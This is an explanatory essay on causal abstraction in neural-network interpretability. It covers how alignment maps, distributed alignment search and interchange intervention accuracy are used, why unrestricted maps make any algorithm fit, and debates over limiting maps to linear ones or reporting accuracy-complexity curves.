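# Charging for Alignment-Map Complexity in Causal Abstraction

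## How alignment maps link a network to an algorithm, and why unlimited maps always succeed

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed and a simple description of a system. It holds when matching interventions on the two have matching effects. For a neural network, the detailed description is the network itself, with its thousands or billions of activations, and the simple one is an algorithm that a person can read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm or reaches the same outputs in another way.

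Testing whether a network implements an algorithm requires an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually train this map. A flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm fit almost any network, so a high score may result from the map's flexibility and tell us little about the network. Several researchers therefore think a score should count for less when it depends on a complex map. They disagree about how to measure complexity, how heavily to penalize it, and whether a penalty is the right solution.

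### Algorithms as causal models

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a chosen value, and everything downstream is then computed from that value as usual. Algorithms and neural networks both fit this description. A network's variables are the activations of its successive layers, with each layer computed from the one before. We can therefore run the same kind of intervention experiment on an algorithm and a network.

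The running example here is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to test reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, x1 to x4, and the correct output is the truth value of

(x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4)

The output is True if both pairs match or both pairs fail to match. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) give True, and (A, B, C, C) gives False.

At least three algorithms solve the task. The first, "both equality relations", computes L = (x1 = x2) and R = (x3 = x4), then compares L with R. The "left equality relation" algorithm stores only L and does the rest in one final step. The "identity of first argument" algorithm copies x1 into a variable and makes all the comparisons in the final step. All three give the same output on every input, so testing a network's outputs cannot show which one it uses. An introduction from Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a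 network that adds three numbers. Even if its sums are always correct, they do not show whether it first adds two of the numbers and then the third.

An interchange intervention can separate the candidates. We run the algorithm on a source input and record the value of one variable, then run it on a base input with that variable forced to the recorded value. For example, with the base (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), L is True, R is False, and the output is False. With the source (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), L is False, R is True, and the output is again False. If we run the base with R set to its value from the source, L and R are both True and the output is True, which neither input produces by itself.

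### The same swap inside a network

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, built a small network by hand that solves the task for these three shapes. It codes each shape as two numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for the pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for the square and (0.682, 0.333) for the triangle. A slightly simplified version works like this. Four neurons in the first hidden layer compare x1 with x2. Two of them hold the differences between the coordinates, the other two hold the same differences with the sign reversed, and all four replace negative values by zero. Their sum, D_L, is a distance between the two objects, and it is zero exactly when they match. Four more neurons do the same for x3 and x4 and give D_R. The remaining layers output False if

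|D_L − D_R| > 0.9 (D_L + D_R)

and True otherwise. For these three shapes, the inequality holds only when one distance is zero and the other is not.

On the base input, the left pair matches, so the left four neurons are all zero. The right four hold 1.494, 0, 0 and 0.123, which gives D_R = 1.617. The network compares 1.617 with 1.455 and outputs False. On the source input, the right pair matches, so the right four neurons are zero. Writing those four zeros into the run on the base makes both distances zero, so the inequality fails and the network outputs True, as the algorithm did.

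A single agreement is weak evidence, but the three shapes allow only 81 inputs, so every case can be checked. There are 6,561 ways to pair a base with a source when swapping L alone, another 6,561 when swapping R alone, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources when swapping both. Geiger and colleagues found that their network and the algorithm agree in every case. The general definition requires this same agreement: intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

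### Alignment maps

The hand-built network is easy to analyse because L and R each have four neurons to themselves. Training need not separate variables this way. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this problem in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a two-neuron network that computes logical AND. Its hidden layer rotates the two inputs, coded as 0 and 1, by 20 degrees, and the network outputs True when the two hidden neurons sum to more than 1.8.

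With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, moving the first input's value across makes the algorithm output True. In the network, the rotation spreads that value over both neurons. Swapping only the first neuron therefore gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs False, which makes it look as if the network does not implement the algorithm. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate, and rotate again, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs True, as the algorithm does.

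An alignment map φ generalises that rotation. It is an invertible function that takes a layer's activations h, a list of d numbers, to d latent variables z = φ(h). The analyst divides the latent variables into blocks, one for each algorithm variable located at that layer, plus a remainder that belongs to no variable. For the algorithm with both equalities,

z = (z_L, z_R, z_rest)

To intervene on R, run the network on the base and on the source up to this layer and apply φ to both hidden states. Replace the base's z_R with the source's. Then apply the inverse of φ and let the rest of the network run:

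h′ = φ⁻¹(z_L from base, z_R from source, z_rest from base)

If nothing is swapped, φ⁻¹ exactly undoes φ, so the map cannot change the network's ordinary behaviour. It affects only what happens under interventions, but this leaves a great deal of freedom in choosing the map.

In practice, researchers set the blocks to values that the network reaches on some input, possibly with another intervention of the same kind already applied, rather than to arbitrary values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call these interventions input-restricted in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), and their main theorem concerns abstraction tested only with them.

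### Training the map and scoring it

Before 2023, finding an alignment meant a brute-force search over groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and their co-authors introduced in that 2023 paper, replaces the search with gradient descent. The network and the algorithm stay frozen, and only φ changes. Each training example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs and a choice of variables to swap. Running the algorithm with that swap gives a target output y*. Running the network with the matching swap through φ gives a probability for each possible output. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, summed over the examples:

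loss(φ) = − Σ log p(y* | base, swap made through φ)

The analyst fixes the size of each block before training. Minimising the loss then pushes φ towards maps under which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Because the loss compares only final outputs, it doesn't otherwise measure whether z_R represents the equality of the right-hand pair, but a low loss is treated as sufficient evidence that it does.

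In their version of the experiment, Sutter and colleagues used a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and each object was a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. They generated 1,280,000 training interventions. For the algorithm with both equalities, a third of these swapped L, a third swapped R and a third swapped both, and they drew the inputs so that each equality held half the time.

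The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. On this task, guessing gives an IIA of about 50%. If the base and the sources are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. IIA also depends on which interventions are counted, because a flexible map can score well on the training interventions without scoring well on held-out ones. The IIA values in the 2023 paper come from the training interventions, whereas Sutter and colleagues measured theirs on 10,000 held-out ones.

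When rotations were the only permitted maps, the score could distinguish between two algorithms that both solve the task perfectly, as one would hope from a test of mechanism. Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 1.00 for the algorithm with both equalities in the first hidden layer of a trained network, where brute-force search over groups of neurons had reached at most 0.60. The identity-of-first-argument algorithm stayed close to 0.50 in the same layer.

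### Four families of map

How much φ can do depends on the map family, the set of functions among which training may choose.

The smallest family of maps contains only the identity, φ(h) = h, so an intervention swaps whole neurons. Researchers must still choose which neurons belong to which variable. Sutter and colleagues did this greedily, adding to each variable's block whichever neuron lowered the loss most.

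Next are orthogonal maps, φ(h) = Wh, where the matrix W preserves lengths and angles, so it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. DAS originally searched this family. Its blocks are perpendicular subspaces, which can lie at any angle to the neuron axes.

A larger family allows any invertible matrix W. The gain over orthogonal maps is easy to miss, since both are linear. Write P for the matrix that keeps the coordinates in the swapped block and sets the others to zero. Under any linear map, the swap changes the base's hidden state to

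h′ = h_base + W⁻¹PW (h_source − h_base)

When the block has a single coordinate, W⁻¹PW measures the difference between the source and the base along one direction and adds a correction along a second. The two directions are the same if W is orthogonal, but if W is only required to be invertible, the map can read a variable along one direction and write it along another. Sutter and colleagues use "linear" only for the orthogonal family, so their results for linear maps do not cover the wider invertible family. Both families assume that networks store variables along straight directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis.

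Non-linear maps drop that presupposition, but they still have to be invertible, and an ordinary neural network generally is not. The 2023 paper had already remarked in a parenthesis that DAS would be well defined for non-linear maps, though harder to implement efficiently. Sutter and colleagues used reversible residual networks, or RevNets, a design that Aidan Gomez and co-authors published in 2017. One reversible layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

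a′ = a + F(b)

b′ = b + G(a′)

Here F and G are small neural networks of any kind. To invert the layer, work backwards:

b = b′ − G(a′)

a = a′ − F(b)

The first line uses only a′ and b′, the layer's outputs. The second also uses b, which the first line has just recovered. Neither line inverts F or G, so they can be any functions, including ones with no inverse. Suppose both square their input, which loses the sign. With a = 1 and b = −2, the layer gives a′ = 1 + 4 = 5 and b′ = −2 + 25 = 23. The two lines then recover b = 23 − 25 = −2 and a = 5 − 4 = 1.

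A stack of such layers is invertible because each layer is. Its capacity depends on the number of layers and the width of F and G. For the hierarchical equality task, Sutter and colleagues used up to ten layers with a hidden width of 16. With enough layers, the family covers every rotation, because a rotation can be broken into steps that each add a linear function of one half to the other half. Unlike a matrix, the stack can also bend the space.

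### What the theorem claims

Sutter and colleagues then asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. Their Theorem 1 shows that for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some alignment map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network, with perfect agreement on every input-restricted intervention. The assumptions are, in plain words, as follows.

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps for ever. Text qualifies, and so do digital images. Lists of arbitrary real numbers do not, which strictly puts the usual version of hierarchical equality outside the theorem. The version with three shapes and 81 inputs is inside.
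2. The network never merges two inputs. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. Every answer is available from every layer. For each possible output there is some hidden vector, whether or not an input ever produces it, from which the remaining layers output that answer as the clear winner.
4. The network is large enough. Each of the algorithm's variables can have a neuron of its own, in an order that respects which variable depends on which, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
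5. The network solves the task.

The fifth assumption limits "any algorithm" to those that compute the same function as the network, because φ changes nothing on ordinary inputs and the two must already agree on them. The theorem does not cover networks that fail the task, although Sutter and colleagues also found high scores in experiments on randomly initialised networks.

The second assumption matters most, as the hand-built network shows by violating it. Any matching left-hand pair produces the same four zeros in the first hidden layer, so that layer doesn't encode which shape the pair contained. Suppose we test the identity-of-first-argument algorithm on this network, with the base (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle). If we replace x1 with its value from a source that begins with two pentagons, the algorithm still outputs True. If the source begins with two squares instead, the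 algorithm compares a square with a pentagon and outputs False. But if the two sources share the same right-hand pair, their hidden states are identical, so the network must respond to both swaps in the same way. No map at that layer, however complex, can score 100%, which means an algorithm can still be ruled out when a network discards information.

Real networks seem to discard very little in this strict sense. Sutter and colleagues passed 1,280,000 random inputs through their trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs with the same hidden state. They also proved that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, almost surely gives different inputs different hidden states when its weights are random, if we ignore rounding error. The third assumption can fail in language models because the last layer can be too narrow for every word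 in the vocabulary to be the top prediction, but exceptions appear to be rare in practice.

### How the proof builds the map

The proof constructs φ explicitly. As an example, suppose that a network trained on the task with three shapes gives each of the 81 inputs a different activation in its first hidden layer, and that L and R are both placed at that layer.

Without a swap at this layer, the network reaches 81 hidden states, one for each input. Number the inputs from 1 to 81, and let φ send the state of input n to the list (n, n, …, n). The proof requires only that each coordinate identify the state by itself, and repeating the number is one way to do this. This step relies on the first assumption, because a countable set of states can always be given distinct real labels. The first coordinate is assigned to L and the second to R, and the others are unused.

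Each variable can now be read from its own coordinate. We get R from the second coordinate by looking up the input with that number and checking whether its x3 equals its x4. The coordinate encodes R only in the sense that it encodes everything about the input.

Next, suppose a swap replaces R from the base, input 10, with R from the source, input 52. The latent variables become (10, 52, 10, …, 10). No ordinary input produces this mixture, so we are still free to choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. The algorithm compares L from input 10 with R from input 52 and outputs True or False. We can then have φ⁻¹ send the mixture to a hidden vector from which the rest of the network gives the same output.

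The third assumption guarantees at least one such vector for each answer. To keep φ invertible, each mixture needs its own vector, which cannot be a state the network already reaches. The network's layers are continuous functions and the right answer wins by a margin, so a small enough change to the hidden vector does not change the output. Each suitable vector is therefore surrounded by a ball of suitable vectors. The ball contains uncountably many points, while the mixtures and reached states are only countable, so an unused vector is always available. In the example, there are 81 × 81 × 81 = 531,441 combinations of serial numbers for L, R and the rest. Of these, 81 are ordinary states, and the other 531,360 are each assigned a vector that yields the algorithm's answer.

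This defines φ on every point the test reaches, but φ must still be an invertible function on the whole space. The unmatched points on each side are the full space minus a countable set, and any two such sets can be matched one to one. Any such matching works, because no intervention in the test reaches these points.

When an algorithm's variables depend on one another and sit at different layers, the proof works upwards from the input, one layer at a time. It shows that three facts carry over from each layer to the next: every variable at the current layer can be read from its own coordinate, every earlier variable can be read from the unused coordinates, and the network's final output matches the algorithm's under all interventions made so far. Under the second assumption, later layers keep different states distinct, so the serial numbers survive and carry the information forward. This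 requires the layers to keep distinct the artificial states that earlier swaps create, as well as the states that ordinary inputs produce.

For this to work, the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and have some vectors that lead to each answer. Everything specific to the algorithm is in φ, which is effectively a table with one entry for each possible mixture. If we replace the algorithm with the identity of the first argument and fill in the table with that algorithm's answers, the IIA is again 100%. A perfect score from an unrestricted map is therefore not evidence for either algorithm over the other.

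### A map that exists and a map that training can find

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that training would find it, that a finite sample of interventions would determine it, or that a map learned from some interventions would work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting, since it requires complete knowledge of the hidden states and of the rest of the network. The map also need not be continuous, whereas every RevNet is. This difference does not matter when the number of inputs is finite, because a large enough RevNet can send any finite set of distinct points to any distinct targets. Such a RevNet can therefore score perfectly on the 81 inputs, although it may be far too large to train.

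The theorem suggests that the identity-of-first-argument algorithm should fit the trained network, but in Sutter and colleagues' experiments its held-out IIA stayed near 50% with a ten-layer RevNet. IIA on the 1,280,000 training interventions never rose above 55% either, so overfitting was not the cause. When they trained on only 1,000 interventions, IIA on those same interventions passed 99%, which shows that the RevNet could memorise a small set. They conclude that it probably lacked the capacity for the function that the proof describes.

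They also measured how hard that function would be by comparing distances between hidden states. In the first hidden layer, the closest states were about 0.0006 apart among inputs that agree on both L and R, and about 0.011 apart, roughly twenty times as far, among inputs that disagree on at least one. By the third layer the ratio was about forty-five. The network still encoded the identity of the first object, but it had squeezed together states that differ only in such details, and a map that reads x1 must separate them again. The algorithm with both equalities does not require this separation, and for it the same RevNet came close to a perfect IIA at all three layers on interventions it had not seen in training.

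Even under a powerful map, the trained network's alignment with the two algorithms differed, because each would need a different amount of map capacity. The theorem doesn't capture this difference because it places no limits on φ. An IIA of 100% means little without knowing what the map could do on its own, which differs for every family between the identity and the unrestricted map. If enough capacity guarantees success, how large a penalty should a given amount of capacity carry?

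## The case for allowing only linear maps

The simplest penalty has two levels. Researchers allow rotations, or invertible linear maps more broadly, without penalty and reject every other map. They do not adjust the IIA of an allowed map for complexity. Most published work does this by default. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for example, considers only invertible linear maps. One exception is *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that included locating causal variables in language models. It lists non-linear maps alongside linear DAS, with a warning that the non-linear maps are highly expressive.

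### The linear representation hypothesis

The two-level penalty depends on the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so we can read its value from how far a hidden state extends along that direction. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) separates this claim from another often made alongside it, that every feature is one-dimensional. It also distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks store some concepts linearly, from a strong version, that they store all concepts linearly.

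One reason to expect linear storage is that each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the current activations. It can therefore recover a variable that lies along a direction in one step, while a variable stored in some other way needs further computation first. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) notes that neuroscientists use a similar heuristic: if a linear function can decode some information, a downstream system can probably read it easily. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) gives some support from probing, having found that two-layer probes had no clear advantage over linear ones at decoding the values of numbers.

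Treating a high IIA as evidence for an algorithm requires only the weak version of the hypothesis, that the network happens to store this variable linearly. A rotation has little capacity to produce a high score when the network doesn't store the variable, although *Perturbation* (2026) points out that linear DAS can find effects even in randomly initialised models. A low IIA counts against an algorithm only under the strong version, because otherwise the network might use the variable but store it where no linear map can isolate it.

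Neither reading requires features to be one-dimensional, since a DAS block can have any number of coordinates. For a variable V, a rotation can work whenever the hidden state splits into two parts in perpendicular subspaces:

h = U_V f(V) + U_rest g(everything else)

The columns of U_V and U_rest span the two subspaces, and f can be any function of V, including one that places seven weekdays around a circle. A swap replaces all of f(V), so the shape of the encoding does not matter. Whether a linear map can capture an encoding depends on whether the variable has its own subspace.

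### The first results with rotations

On hierarchical equality, the perfect score that Geiger and colleagues reported in 2023 depended on the intervention size and the layer. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, IIA for the algorithm with both equalities was 0.88 at size 1 (the smallest they tried), 0.97 at size 2, and 1.00 at size 8. With size 8, IIA fell to 0.57 in the second hidden layer and 0.50, or chance, in the third. These figures are the best of three runs.

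They then tested whether the subspace for the left equality held the equality itself or just the two objects. Keeping the first rotation fixed, they trained a second one to find the identity of the first object inside that subspace. It scored 0.50 to 0.51, so the subspace seems to store the relation without the objects.

Their other experiment used BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because taxis are cars. A negation reverses the relation, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails its counterpart in the second, and another for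 whether the sentences contain a negation. Geiger and colleagues searched only the hidden state from which BERT makes its final classification. At layer 9 the algorithm reached an IIA of 0.96 with blocks of 64 dimensions, 0.99 with 128 and 1.00 with 256.

The nine scores listed for brute-force search over unrotated neurons on this task match the nine for hierarchical equality to the second decimal, probably because of a copying error. This makes the comparison with brute-force search less reliable, but the advantage of rotation doesn't depend on it. The other baseline, the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one, never exceeded 0.51.

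A bigger reason not to take IIA at face value is that a rival algorithm, which stores only the identity of the word in the first sentence, scored up to 0.96 at the same layer. The variable for word entailment had a perfect score under a linear map, but when the researchers trained a second rotation inside its subspace, they recovered word identity with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that BERT was storing the two words there rather than a variable for their relation.

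### A linear search that came back negative

A useful limit must allow hypotheses to fail, and rotations can fail badly even in a large model. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carry in multi-digit addition inside Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model. Dalton compared a checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning with the final model, which had also undergone preference training and reinforcement learning.

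Suppose the base problem is 2342 + 1423 = 3765, where no carry enters the tens column, and the source problem is 5137 + 2618 = 7755, where one does. If a swap moves only that carry into the base problem, the model should answer 3775. Dalton chose problems of this kind, in which the swapped carry should change one digit of the answer and leave the outgoing carry unchanged. The search used Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that learns the size of the block along with the rotation, with 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for tuning and 64 held out for the final test. Dalton screened four of the 32 layers at two places in the model's column-by-column working, then compared three random seeds at the best site.

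On the held-out pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the earlier checkpoint (1 of 64) and 12.5% for the final model (8 of 64). The learned blocks took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, and a rotation of that space has over eight million free parameters, so the search had plenty of parameters to adjust. The target digit alone changed as predicted in only 1.6% and 14.1% of cases, so the whole-answer criterion was not too strict. Linear probes could still partly recover the incoming carry. At the end of the prompt, their accuracy averaged over layers was 71% for the earlier checkpoint and 74% for the final model, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

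The cause of the failure is harder to identify. Dalton lists non-linear encoding as one possible explanation, along with a poor choice of site, failed optimisation, and the possibility that the model has no variable matching the textbook carry. The results include no training score, which would have shown whether the rotation failed to fit the training data or fitted it but failed to generalise. They also lack a positive control, meaning a variable that the same search could find in the same model.

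Another of Dalton's experiments makes non-linearity seem the less likely explanation. Dalton swapped entire hidden states without a learned map, screening 31 layer boundaries on 16 problems and then testing the best setting, eight tokens at layer 27, on 64 new pairs. The swap never produced the full predicted answer, and it made the predicted digit more probable than the original one in only 42% of cases. Copying a whole state moves a variable however the network encodes it, so non-linear encoding at that site cannot explain the failure. The copy also transfers everything else in the state, which makes the result harder to interpret, but I would expect at least some effect on the target digit if the carry were there and in use.

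*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) reports a negative result that is much easier to interpret. The study used DAS on Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, with questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, subspaces of at most 16 dimensions isolated both the starting point and the number of steps with an IIA above 95% on months, weekdays and hours. Just after that block, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while IIA for the answer rose to nearly 100%. The successful search before the block is the positive control that Dalton's study lacks, and it supports reading the fall as the point where the model uses up its inputs.

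### Non-linear variables in language models

Geiger, Harding and Icard state that no pretrained large language model is known to realise a causal variable non-linearly. They cite work on arithmetic, entity binding, factual recall, syntax and several other tasks in which linear maps found the variables. But they observe that all of this work assumes linearity. Researchers who search only with linear maps will never find a non-linear variable, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence against non-linear variables than one would expect from the number of studies.

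Newer findings have not produced a clear counterexample. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a learned non-linear intervention on one behavioural feature works better than its linear version, but this does not show that the feature lacks a subspace of its own. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) intervened on representations of instructions at pairs of layers and found that the effects combine non-linearly. However, a network can store two variables along separate directions and still combine them non-linearly, as any network that solves hierarchical equality must do. The claim therefore still stands, with the caveat that few people have looked elsewhere.

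### Onion representations

The best evidence against the strong hypothesis comes from much smaller networks. Csordás and colleagues, including two of the inventors of DAS, trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn at random from a set of 30. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single hidden state, so after the last symbol that state must hold the whole sequence. Accuracy ranged from 95% for the smallest network to 100% for the larger ones.

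The researchers first used a version of DAS to look for a separate subspace for each position, then for each pair of neighbouring symbols. Both searches failed on the smallest networks. They then noticed that these networks let in less of each new symbol as the sequence went on. This suggested that the networks store every position in the same directions, with smaller magnitudes for later symbols. They called these onion representations, because the network has to peel off the largest layer to reach the next.

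We can do something similar with one number. To store the digits 3, 1 and 2, write 3.12. Changing the middle digit to 7 means adding 0.6, but we can only work that out by knowing that the digit is now 1, and to see the 1 we must first identify the 3 and remove it. A linear map on a single number can only rescale it, so a swap would exchange all three digits together. The onion intervention works in the same way as adding 0.6. It replaces the symbol at position j by adding the difference between two learned symbol vectors, scaled for that position:

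h′ = h + s_j (e_new − e_old)

The share of interventions that produced the predicted sequence depended heavily on the size of the hidden state:

| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one symbol per subspace | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, pairs of symbols | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

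The evidence comes from the first two columns, where both linear searches fail. The bottom row alone would prove little, since the onion intervention also works on large networks that have a linear subspace for each position. As a control, Csordás and colleagues ran DAS on equally small networks that did not receive their own previous output as input while repeating the sequence. DAS succeeded on these networks, so small size alone does not make it fail.

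This encoding is fully non-linear, because no position has its own subspace. It is uncertain how widely such encoding occurs. The code suits a network that reads its memory in a fixed order, and it appeared only when space was tight. With separate directions for 30 symbols in nine positions, a network must distinguish 270 directions, while the onion code needs only 30. Csordás and colleagues suspect that language models are similarly short of space, since they pack many features into each hidden state, but they did not test transformers.

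### Othello boards and circles of weekdays

Linear maps also work in two other well-known cases. The first is a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) showed that non-linear probes could recover the board from its activations, while linear probes did poorly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg replaced the labels black, white and empty with labels for whether a square belonged to the player about to move, to the opponent, or to nobody. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels. With the colour labels, they never got above 75.0%, while non-linear probes reached 98.7%.

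The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. A direction for "mine" therefore corresponds to black on half the moves and white on the other half, which a linear probe for colour cannot track. Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses these directions by adding a vector to change the ownership of a square, then comparing the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 using the earlier non-linear method and 2.72 with no intervention.

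The Othello dispute therefore gives no example of a board that only a non-linear map can find. It does show that a linear search can fail because the analyst chose the wrong variable, which remains a possible explanation for the missing carry. It also gives some support to the linear limit, because non-linear probes work with both descriptions of the board, while linear probes work better with the one that matches the model's own directions.

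The second case concerns features with more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of a place would be reducible in this sense. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which do not split this way. But each circle lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and they describe their features as linear in that sense. A two-dimensional DAS block can swap one weekday for another, so these features are evidence against requiring features to be one-dimensional, but not against allowing only linear maps.

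Later work has changed our understanding of what the circles do. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) found little evidence that points between two weekdays on the circle represent anything, and describes the weekdays as seven separate spokes. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B does not use the circle of months to calculate the month six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and later converts 14 to February. Those features are also circular, and linear probes can locate and steer them.

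### One point on a curve

Fixing the map family measures accuracy at only one point on the accuracy-complexity curve. For the recurrent network with 64 units, accuracy with linear maps is 0.00 or 0.01, which is also what we would expect if the network had not stored the symbols at all. The onion intervention reaches 0.87, but it uses a more complex map than the linear family allows.

The same uncertainty affects hierarchical equality. With rotations, the two equalities no longer seem to exist as separate variables by the third hidden layer, yet Sutter and colleagues' RevNet recovered them almost perfectly at that depth in their own network. The RevNet may have found variables that the network represents nonlinearly, or it may have reconstructed them from the remaining information. Allowing only linear maps lets researchers avoid deciding between these explanations, but only by excluding the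 RevNet result.

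## The case for reporting the whole accuracy-complexity curve

Researchers can vary the limit on map complexity and report the best IIA they reach at each level, which gives an accuracy-complexity curve for one network and one algorithm. Readers who trust only rotations can look at the low-complexity end, and readers who accept RevNets can look further along. The argument for reporting the whole curve is that no single limit is right. A limit strict enough to rule out alignments that the map itself creates may also rule out real ones, as happened when linear maps missed the symbols in small recurrent networks.

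The proposal comes from research on probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations without intervening on the network. A powerful probe can learn the task by itself, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the activations. Many researchers responded by using only linear probes. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) argued that choosing probes for accuracy alone or simplicity alone leads to absurd conclusions, and that researchers should compare representations across the whole trade-off between the two.

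### Why accuracy alone fails

The objection to accuracy comes from information theory. Let S be a sentence, T the linguistic property we want to read, and R the network's representation of the sentence. The mutual information I(T; R) is the amount by which knowing R reduces our uncertainty about T. The network computes R from S, so R cannot contain anything about T that S lacks, and I(T; R) is at most I(T; S). Now suppose that different sentences always produce different representations. Knowing R then identifies the sentence, and the two quantities are equal:

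I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) = H(T) − H(T | S) = I(T; S)

Here H(T) is our uncertainty about T at the start, and H(T | R) is what remains once we know R.

An ideal probe would therefore do equally well on every network, trained or untrained, that represents different sentences differently. Pimentel had made this argument with other co-authors earlier in 2020, and Pimentel and colleagues accept that a search for the most accurate probe measures how well the sentence predicts the property, regardless of which representation is used.

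Sutter and colleagues make the same assumption about hidden states in their theorem, citing the earlier probing work. This leads to the same scoring problem, because every algorithm the theorem covers gets 100% accuracy when there is no limit on the alignment map's complexity.

### Why simplicity alone fails

A linear probe multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, which has one row for each possible tag, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

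p(t | h) = softmax(Wh)

One natural measure of its complexity is the rank of W, the number of independent directions in h that the probe uses. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had already varied the rank, and BERT did better than ELMo, an older language model, at every rank. Pimentel and colleagues mostly used the nuclear norm instead, the sum of W's singular values, because it is easier to optimise. They also added baselines that have no access to context. One of these, the one-hot code, gives each word its own vector, the same in every sentence. Among the simplest probes, one-hot codes gave the best accuracy in all five languages tested.

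This happens because most words have a usual part of speech. A lookup table that gives each known word its most frequent tag in the training data scores 86% in English and 72% in Marathi, the lowest of the five languages. A very weak probe can use little beyond the identity of the word, so it does best on a representation that encodes only word identity. Anyone who judged representations by their simplest probes would conclude that such a representation encodes more grammar than BERT.

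Alignment maps have a similar problem. The simplest family contains only the identity map, under which the score depends on whether a variable lines up with individual neurons. The small network that computes AND failed the neuron swap only because its hidden layer was rotated by 20 degrees. If we scored networks by their simplest maps, this one would get a low score even though a simple rotation recovers the variable exactly.

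### Frontier, dominance and hypervolume

Suppose each trained probe has a complexity c and an accuracy a. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other trained probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such probes. We can draw the frontier as a curve f(c), the best accuracy that any probe of complexity c or less achieves. The curve never falls as c increases, because raising the complexity limit never excludes a probe.

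One representation dominates another if its curve is at least as high at every complexity and higher somewhere. Pimentel and colleagues also pool the probes for all representations and ask which representations supply points on the joint frontier. For English parts of speech, with complexity measured by the nuclear norm, one-hot codes supply the simple end and ALBERT, a relative of BERT, supplies the complex end, while BERT itself supplies no points. Neither one-hot codes nor ALBERT dominates the other.

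The hypervolume reduces a curve to one number. With only two objectives it is simply the area under the curve, up to a maximum complexity C. Dividing by C gives the curve's average height:

area = (1/C) ∫ f(c) dc, for c from 0 to C

The analyst has to choose C whenever the measure has no natural upper limit. Pimentel and colleagues capped the nuclear norm at 400 for the areas they report. They also advise against publishing the area without the curve, because a single number hides the trade-off the method was meant to show.

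### Parts of speech, arc labels and parsing

The experiments covered Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. In part-of-speech labelling, the probe has to name a word's tag. In arc labelling, it is given two grammatically linked words and has to name their relation, such as subject or object. In dependency parsing, it has to find the links by choosing which word each word in a sentence depends on. Parsing is much harder than the other two tasks because each choice involves the whole sentence.

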